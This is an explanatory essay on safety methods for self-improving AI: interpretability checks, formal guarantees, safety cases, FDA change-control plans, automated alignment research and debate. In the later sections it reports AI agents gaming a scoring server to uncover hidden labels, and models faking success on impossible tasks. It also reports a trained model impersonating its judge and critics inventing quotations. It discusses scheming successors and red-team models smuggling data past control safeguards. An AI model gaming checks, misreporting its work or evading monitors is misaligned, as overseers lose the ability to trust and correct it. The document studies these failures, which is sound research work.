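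Interpretability can still be useful without a full explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. Ordinary tests of behaviour could miss that difference, which matters a great deal to a developer who repairs a fault and then builds on the repaired model.

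The best evidence comes from changing something inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, whose researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour, which the researchers could not have established just by labelling it.

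Without such checks, researchers using interpretability tools can find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to track the people's emotions. Several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

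### A fresh check for every successor

Fermi's team could use the same kind of foil at every layer of the pile because neutrons stayed the same as the pile grew. Interpretability researchers have no guarantee that what they measure will stay the same from one model to the next. In Cammarata's work on Inception v1, a change of architecture alone took the last layer from almost unreadable to almost fully readable. That change came from improvements that engineers had introduced to help networks learn, and a later change could make networks harder to understand.

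The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the text. The neurons of a successor with a different router, or none, might therefore look much less selective under the same tool. However, inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model in Tigges's paper and notes that that model's router works differently.

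Some tools have to be rebuilt for each model. A sparse autoencoder learns from one network's internal activity and is of little use on a network with a different structure. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) of the research organisation Transluce proposes training an AI to answer questions about another model, such as whether that model has an objective it would deny if asked. This overseer would learn from many experiments on one "subject model". If it works, it could be far more practical than examining neurons one at a time, but a new subject model would need new experiments, and researchers would have to find out how much of the overseer's earlier training still applied.

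A developer can check a tool on each successor by planting a known trait in a copy and seeing whether the tool finds it, as Højmark and colleagues did with models trained to please a known party. If the tool misses the trait, it needs repair. Finding the trait is weaker evidence that the tool works, because a small amount of extra training probably leaves a shallower trait than a long RL run does, and the tool could find the shallower trait but miss the deeper one.

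These checks also take time. If recalibrating the tools takes three weeks, it fills less than a quarter of the time between generations when a new one arrives every three months, but most of that time if AI shortens the interval to one month. If the interval falls to two weeks, the next successor would be finished before anyone had checked the last one. Unless the checks speed up as much as the training does, the developer has to either hold back each successor or build on one whose internals nobody has examined with a working tool.

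## Formal guarantees and safety cases

Engineers often certify systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. They choose an important property, such as an aircraft's ability to fly after losing an engine, and gather strong grounds for believing that the system has it. For self-improving AI, researchers could try to prove that a system stays within stated limits. Developers could also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

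### Three parts and a refrigerator

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee. Every such design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
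- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

Control engineers already work this way on narrow problems. Suppose an AI controls a vaccine refrigerator that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Once a minute, the AI turns the cooling on or off, trying to use as little electricity as possible.

In the world model, the inside warms by 0.05 to 0.2 °C a minute with the cooling off and cools by 0.1 to 0.3 °C with it on. The specification is that the temperature is between 2 and 8 °C at every minute. The designers add a simple rule: the cooling is always on at 6 °C or above and always off at 4 °C or below, and the AI decides only in between. The verifier then checks every temperature in the permitted range:

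1. From 6 to 8 °C the cooling is on, so the next reading is between 5.7 and 7.9 °C.
2. From 2 to 4 °C the cooling is off, so the next reading is between 2.05 and 4.2 °C.
3. Between 4 and 6 °C the AI may do either, so the next reading is between 3.7 and 6.2 °C.

All of these results lie between 2 and 8 °C, so a refrigerator that starts in that range stays in it. The verifier only has to handle this design and may reject any design it can't prove safe, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof.

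The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, so the owner could replace the AI with a far more capable one and keep the proof. This is the main attraction of the approach for RSI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that checking each new system will cost much less once good specifications and verification methods exist, whereas developers have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with every model.

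But the proof applies only to the world model. If someone leaves the door open and the inside warms by 0.5 °C a minute with the cooling on, the vaccines will go from 6 °C to above 8 °C in about five minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability of at least

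(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of error is one in a million each minute, the guarantee holds with 99.86% probability for a day but only 59% for a year. A 99.9% guarantee for a year would require an error rate of about one in 500 million per minute. Someone has to estimate the actual rate from experience with refrigerators, because it can't be derived from the proof.

### The same parts for an AI research agent

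An AI research agent writes training code, chooses data, runs experiments and reports the results. A world model for this agent would have to include the successor it helps train, because the agent's work mainly changes how the successor behaves. Predicting that change requires a theory of training, which researchers still lack. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 (no world model) to 5 (a guarantee that holds in every possible world). Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank at 3. A developer who used a trained network to predict how a successor would behave would be at 1.

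Parts of the specification would be easy to write, such as rules that the agent must never change the monitoring code or exceed its compute budget. But nobody has expressed mathematically the most important requirement, that the successor pursues what its developers intend and lets them correct it. On a scale of specifications from 0 to 7, exact rules for a few limited properties rank at 3, and written principles interpreted by an opaque AI rank at 2.

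The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated red-teaming, where a program searches for inputs that make the AI fail, is level 4. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have not covered.

The refrigerator's proof also depends on how little its AI can do. An AI that can only turn the cooling on or off can't do much harm while the temperature is between 4 and 6 °C, however clever it is. If its successor can also send messages to the staff, it can influence them in a way the world model leaves out. A research agent produces code, data and written arguments, and a verifier that allowed only a few safe outputs would also prevent most of the research.

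### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple launched in 2024. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

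The plan has since narrowed. In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing teams to develop specialised AI for the programme. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected AI companies to produce many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

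ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has so far produced mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists about twenty theory projects, some finished and some still active, meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an applications phase with nine research teams. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 specialists and built mathematical models of the process, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled a planned second phase for physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

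Cybersecurity is a sensible choice for the programme, because formal verification has already worked there. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research project whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But secure software is a much smaller goal than a guarantee for powerful AI. The programme ends in late 2027, about when METR's latest trend in the length of tasks AI can complete would reach tasks that take people two months.

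### Objections and replies

Many doubt that anyone can model people and society well enough for a guarantee to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. The model can also allow for a set of possible behaviours rather than predict what each person will do, and the verifier can check the system against all of them. But if the set is wide enough, almost no system passes. For example, if the set includes everything readers might do with a chemistry lesson, the verifier has to block chemistry lessons.

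They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could plan reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI might need to know about only one weakness to cause such harm, whereas a safety guarantee has to account for all of them. The AI's own world model might also be inside a network that nobody can interpret.

The best reply from proponents of formal guarantees is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal world model at least states them where regulators and the public can challenge them. The history of bridge engineering also supports their case. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Still, tests have one advantage over proofs, which is that they can expose a system to conditions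 no engineer thought of, such as open refrigerator doors during a trial in a busy clinic.

Harm is also hard to specify. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm and model what happens to people who follow the advice. Designers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable system may satisfy it without preventing the harm. For example, if the refrigerator's specification refers to the thermometer's reading instead of the actual temperature, an AI that can recalibrate the thermometer could meet the specification while the vaccines spoil.

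Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches share this difficulty, because they also have to define what the AI should aim for. AI can help by finding cases where two draft specifications conflict, so that people can choose between them. A whole system is also sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

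Limited specifications can be valuable too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, AI chips with a time limit or a remote off switch, and data centres that enforce caps on compute. Guarantees like these would help people stop or slow recursive self-improvement even if they didn't know the successor's goals. They could also help rivals who don't trust each other, because each could check the other's proof.

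A system with a correct specification and proof can still fail if it differs from the model used in the proof. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready. In a refrigerator, for example, a rise of more than 0.2 °C in a minute would trigger an alarm and turn on a second cooler. They also suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. These measures work when the fault appears slowly or the damage is reversible, but a backup could do little after an AI agent had copied itself to an outside computer.

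### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took scarce, highly specialised labour, and hoped AI would take over much of it. By late 2026 AI had done so. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% of them came with code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code.

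Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the version in the example is false because a, b and c can all be 0. That mistake is harmless, because Lean will reject any attempted proof of it. A misstatement that is true but weaker than the original is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

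*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Xena sees no reason to expect such checks to fail, but found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result at all, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Some statements are also very long. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Specialists agree on the exact mathematical objects being defined, but there is no comparable agreement on the meaning of "harm" or "what the developers intend".

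AI can prove properties of software at a large scale when a specification already exists. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs rule out memory errors for all inputs up to 64 megabytes. A proof for a program of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, far more than people could write by hand for every library. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

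The researchers didn't have to write a new specification for each library, because they converted its existing tests automatically. Every library should avoid memory errors, whatever else it does. AI research has some requirements of this kind too. If an agent rewrites training code to make it faster, the new code should give the same results as the old, and a proof of this would be valuable. But a change meant to make the successor more capable must alter its behaviour, so the developer can't prove that nothing has changed and has to specify which changes are acceptable.

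People who sell or fund verification have reached a similar view. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), written for the company Runtime Verification, that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the same places, and her programme funds tools that help people inspect them. If verifying a system takes 100 days, 70 of them spent on the proof, AI that eliminated nearly all the proof time would make the work more than three times as fast, but the 30 days spent deciding what to prove would remain.

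### Safety cases

A safety case can combine proofs with other evidence. It starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use, such as "this refrigerator will keep vaccines between 2 and 8 °C for a year, with a probability of at least 99.9%". The argument divides this into smaller claims: the controller follows its rule, the inside warms no faster than the model assumes, and the backup starts when it should. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a proof, measurements in real clinics or tests of the alarm.

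This structure makes weak points easier to find. If the main cooler and the backup each fail on one day in a thousand, a designer might claim that both fail on only one day in a million. The claim is correct if the failures are independent, but not if both coolers share a power supply. A company that relies on two AI monitors faces the same question when both come from the same base model.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* illustrates another common gap with an AI agent that handles a charity's donor records. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, the charity can say that it saw no leaks, which is much weaker than saying that the agent will not or cannot leak. Even if the tests are representative, zero failures in 10,000 only rules out failure rates above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the roughly one billion agent decisions that Anthropic monitored in August 2026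 would include about 300,000 failures. The 0.03% limit also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests, and a model that recognises tests may not.

In 2025 researchers sketched safety cases for AI that works inside an AI company. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a research agent that might sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. Its developers train it through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The case for its safety relies on four claims:

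1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

Developers can test whether an agent is good at debate. Showing that it is also honest is harder, because that requires knowing what the training has produced, and interpretability methods can't yet show this. Buhl and colleagues present their safety case sketch as a guide to the research needed to make the argument convincing.

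*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument for safety that doesn't assume the agent is honest. A test team builds models that try to smuggle out sensitive data, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The argument works only if these models are at least as good at smuggling as the real agent could be. In recursive self-improvement, a successor may be better at it than any model the test team can build.

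Anthropic has also tried the approach on a real model. Its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report argued that the risk from harmful autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 was very low, though not negligible. Outsiders can dispute individual parts of such a document, as METR did with the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release, independent verification of safety claims and controls on internal deployment among the gaps in regulation. Internal deployment is especially important for recursive self-improvement because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

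### When the system changes after approval

The evidence in a safety case comes from one version of a system. Suppose the refrigerator's owner installs a compressor that cools faster, by up to 2.5 °C a minute. If the AI turns it on at 4.1 °C, the temperature can drop to 1.6 °C, which puts freeze-sensitive vaccines at risk. The old proof no longer applies, even though the new compressor is better by the usual measure.

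The proof shows which compressors would be safe. The AI can turn on the cooling only when the temperature is above 4 °C, so any compressor that cools by no more than 2 °C a minute keeps the temperature above 2 °C. A regulator could approve all such compressors in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme of this kind for medical devices, including software that uses AI. A significant change to a device normally requires a new review, which is awkward for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan has three parts:

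- a description of the specific changes that the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Under the plan, the company can release the updated program without another review only if the program still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Using the program to detect tumours would be a new purpose, so it would need a new application.

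The scheme also limits gradual decline. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the law requires it to use the version that preceded any changes made under the plan. Otherwise each version could be slightly worse than the last and still pass as equivalent. With a loss of one percentage point per comparison, a program could fall from 95% to 75% after twenty comparisons.

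An AI company could use such a plan to approve in advance any change that makes training code faster without changing the results, and still require a new safety case for changes to rewards, training data, monitors or safety tests. It would also have to review the combined effect of many small changes.

Open-ended self-improvement doesn't fit the rest of the scheme. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the company can describe and test. In full RSI, AI invents methods that nobody had thought of when the plan was written, and the aim is to produce successors more capable than any system people have tested. If a plan were broad enough to allow this, reviewers would no longer know much about what they were approving. Narrowing it enough to fix that would send the most important changes back for review, and the reviewers would again need some way to judge a successor they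 can't predict.

The medical scheme also relies on tests that are independent of the program being updated. Doctors can establish from other evidence whether a patient had a stroke, and the program has no goal that depends on the answer. An AI research agent may help write the tests for its successor, or have enough information about them to train the successor to pass. An update could then meet every pass mark in the plan even though the system had lost the property the tests were meant to measure.

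## Using AI to do the missing safety research

The guarantees and tests described so far depend on things nobody has yet, such as a theory of training or a precise definition of good behaviour. Many people hope that AI will supply them. According to Conitzer, automating alignment research is a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the frontier companies.

The companies already plan to have AI do most of their research. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, quotes OpenAI's aim of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. Piper expects the human role to shrink to reading AI-written reports on AI-run experiments. If safety researchers kept working without AI, they would fall further behind with each generation of models.

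### How the plan works

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a version of the plan in order to criticise it. The authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last:

1. Developers build a first agent that can do practical safety work, such as running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
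2. People and many copies of this agent study how to align its successor. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the successor goes to work and joins the research on the agent after it.
4. People delegate more in each round, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

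The plan resembles a proof by induction. People need to establish trust in only one fairly weak agent, and each agent then deals with a successor only slightly more capable than itself. In the early rounds, people set the goals and judge the evidence. Later, agents also invent the measures of success and write the safety assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

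### The weak-to-strong study

The plan needs AI that can do useful alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI can do such research on the open problem of how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without limiting it to the supervisor's level. This problem resembles that of people supervising superhuman AI.

The supervisor was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. It learned from the supervisor's labels, some of which were wrong. The score was the performance gap recovered:

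PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% right and training on correct labels would give 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each in its own workspace, with a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts. They recovered 97% in five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had a different and deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the researchers.

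The researchers found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive but called a few "alien". One alien method mainly kept training examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples. It measured similarity using the strong model's internal representations. A wrong label tends to differ from the labels of similar examples, so this removed some of the supervisor's mistakes. The method recovered 75% of the gap.

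The comparison with the researchers is biased towards the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap when the student judged answers to maths problems and 47% when it judged code, which was still double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made results worse for code.

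The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had recovered 78%. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about the method that recovered 97%.

The agents cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the overall score rose, which revealed the correct label. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

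The study shows that agents can do original research when success can be measured with a number. Anthropic chose the problem for that reason, and people wrote the scoring rule. Calculating the score required the correct labels, which nobody will have for a model whose work humans can't judge. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents for work without a clear score, such as deciding what a research project should cover. Agents could then do much more safety research, but the study did not test this.

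### How errors could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages anything. Agents and reviewers could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Agents that learn from this judgement will make systematic errors that reviewers miss.
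3. These errors will be harder to catch than the errors in human research.
4. Researchers cannot safely wait for events to expose them.

The first premise does not cover all research. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, and people can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to define one. Deciding what a safety test implies is much harder. A developer cannot put a powerful model in a position to do great harm and watch what happens, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real model. The researchers who tested o3 for reward-seeking had the same difficulty interpreting negative results on unfamiliar models.

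The second and third premises depend largely on what training does to errors. For example, an agent's reports might contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones would catch 100 errors and miss 100. If training on their feedback then removed all the obvious errors, they would catch 10 and miss 90. The research would look ten times as reliable because reviewers would catch 90% fewer errors, but the number of errors they miss would fall by only 10%.

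Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents produce far more research than people, which pressures reviewers to read quickly. Some of the agents' arguments may eventually be beyond human understanding.

The paper does not measure how common such errors are, but it cites evidence that models misreport their work. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on such tasks. People could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The results show that these models tend to produce work that only looks right, but not how often such work would get past a careful reviewer.

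The fourth premise seems too strong for the early rounds. Physicists gave up the ether, a medium they had thought carried light, because experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers could also learn from failures, as long as the agents were too weak for a wrong assessment to cause a catastrophe. The early rounds would then provide a record of how often assessments were right. However, that record would come from agents whose faults people can still recognise, so it might not hold for later agents.

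### Ten papers that agree

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each test whether a successor is scheming. An honest successor passes every test, while a scheming one has a one-in-three chance of passing each. Before the tests, the successor is equally likely to be scheming or honest. If the tests are independent and the successor passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

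Suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming successor passes every test. After ten passes, the probability that the successor is scheming is still about 1 in 11. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely change this. A single test that did not depend on the theory, and that a schemer again had a one-in-three chance of passing, would reduce it to about 1 in 31.

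Agreement between AI agents doing research is especially likely to mislead, because copies of one model share the same parameters and training data. People share biases too, but they differ more from each other. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections between papers can be hard to find and can change suddenly. For instance, if a successor learned to influence its own training, the argument of every paper that assumed it could not would fail at once. An agent could pick a few key papers for people to read, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

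Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people cannot reliably judge. Developers could train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. This requires a way to predict what carries over, which is part of the missing theory of training. Developers could also improve the judging through scalable oversight, methods that let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger AI systems.

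### Debate and its guarantee

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, proposed one such method with colleagues in 2018. In this method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI, and training rewards the winner.

Debate can help a judge who cannot follow the whole argument. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with about a million steps. The first debater states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the second debater chooses a half that does. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems this way than it could solve alone, provided both debaters have unlimited computing power.

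In practice, a debater may know that an opponent's conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by breaking the argument about an easy question into claims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. This "obfuscated arguments problem" appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the second debater no longer has to find the error. A "prover" divides its claim into parts, and an "estimator" gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it cannot do this reliably, the estimator wins.

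For example, a claim might depend on 100 independent parts all being true. If the estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being true, the whole claim has only a 37% chance. If the prover has hidden a false part where neither side can find it, it has no good way to attack these estimates.

The theorem guarantees that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computing power as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The 100-part argument is unstable, because raising each part from 99% to 99.9% raises the whole from 37% to 90%. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false,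 and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

The guarantee assumes that people correctly judge the small questions at the end of the debate and that training produces skilled debaters. It also applies on average over many questions, while a company needs the right answer about one particular successor. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a safety assessment divides neatly into parts. Experts may disagree about the small questions, and no existing protocol satisfactorily handles parts whose uncertainties are connected. If the 100 parts in the example were all true or all false together, the claim would have a probability of 99% instead of 37%.

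### Debate in practice

The best recent test is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the rewards. The researchers trained a model on difficult maths problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

When the model was trained only to satisfy the judge, it learned to deceive the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that attacked each answer before the judge decided. Accuracy stayed close to its peak through many further training steps.

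Performance peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two. The stability matters more than this small gain, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the answer it was attacking. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to deceive the judge unless developers restrict them. Finding the right restrictions took some trial and error, which will be harder on questions where nobody knows the answers.

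*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helps a judge if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five model pairs tested met both conditions. A single critique worked as well as a longer debate. Developers could check both conditions in advance, but only on problems with known answers.

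Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Even with debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time. They also could not judge thousands of debates a day, so an automated research programme would mostly have to use AI judges, and the evidence that debate helps them is weaker.

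### The last alignment work people do

Conitzer's objection would apply even if debate worked well. Conitzer considers fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because creating the final automated researcher is "the last bit of alignment work we do". Once people have started the process and stepped back, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not.

He considers one possible exception, an automated researcher that could simulate people faithfully and so might in effect keep consulting them. Nobody can build such a simulation now. An imperfect one would rely on a learned model of people, and an AI that developers had tried to align would probably contain such a model anyway. He also notes that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, which he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw. People who had already stepped back from the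 research could not respond to the next new failure.

The objection shows that full delegation is a single decision that people may be unable to reverse, but that decision need not turn out badly. An AI that does honest research and stops when a problem is beyond its abilities may be much easier to build than a superintelligence that is safe in every respect. But developers would need evidence that they had built such an AI, and getting it would involve all the difficulties of a safety assessment.

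One reply is to delegate only part of the work. Conitzer agrees that some help from highly capable AI seems a good idea. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them, though they expect the ideas to get harder to understand and verify if agents are rewarded only for results. The volume of research is a more immediate limit. If agents produce 2,000 results a week and people can review only 20, 99% will go unreviewed, and the safety of the next model will depend mostly on those.

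Developers could also delegate the problems that are easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten known faults, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information, out of small open models. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that the researchers had kept back one extra test for each fault. The top method improved the model on the extra test in all ten cases.

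For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a smaller trial that closely resembled the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further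 training on other tasks. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is new and has no test.

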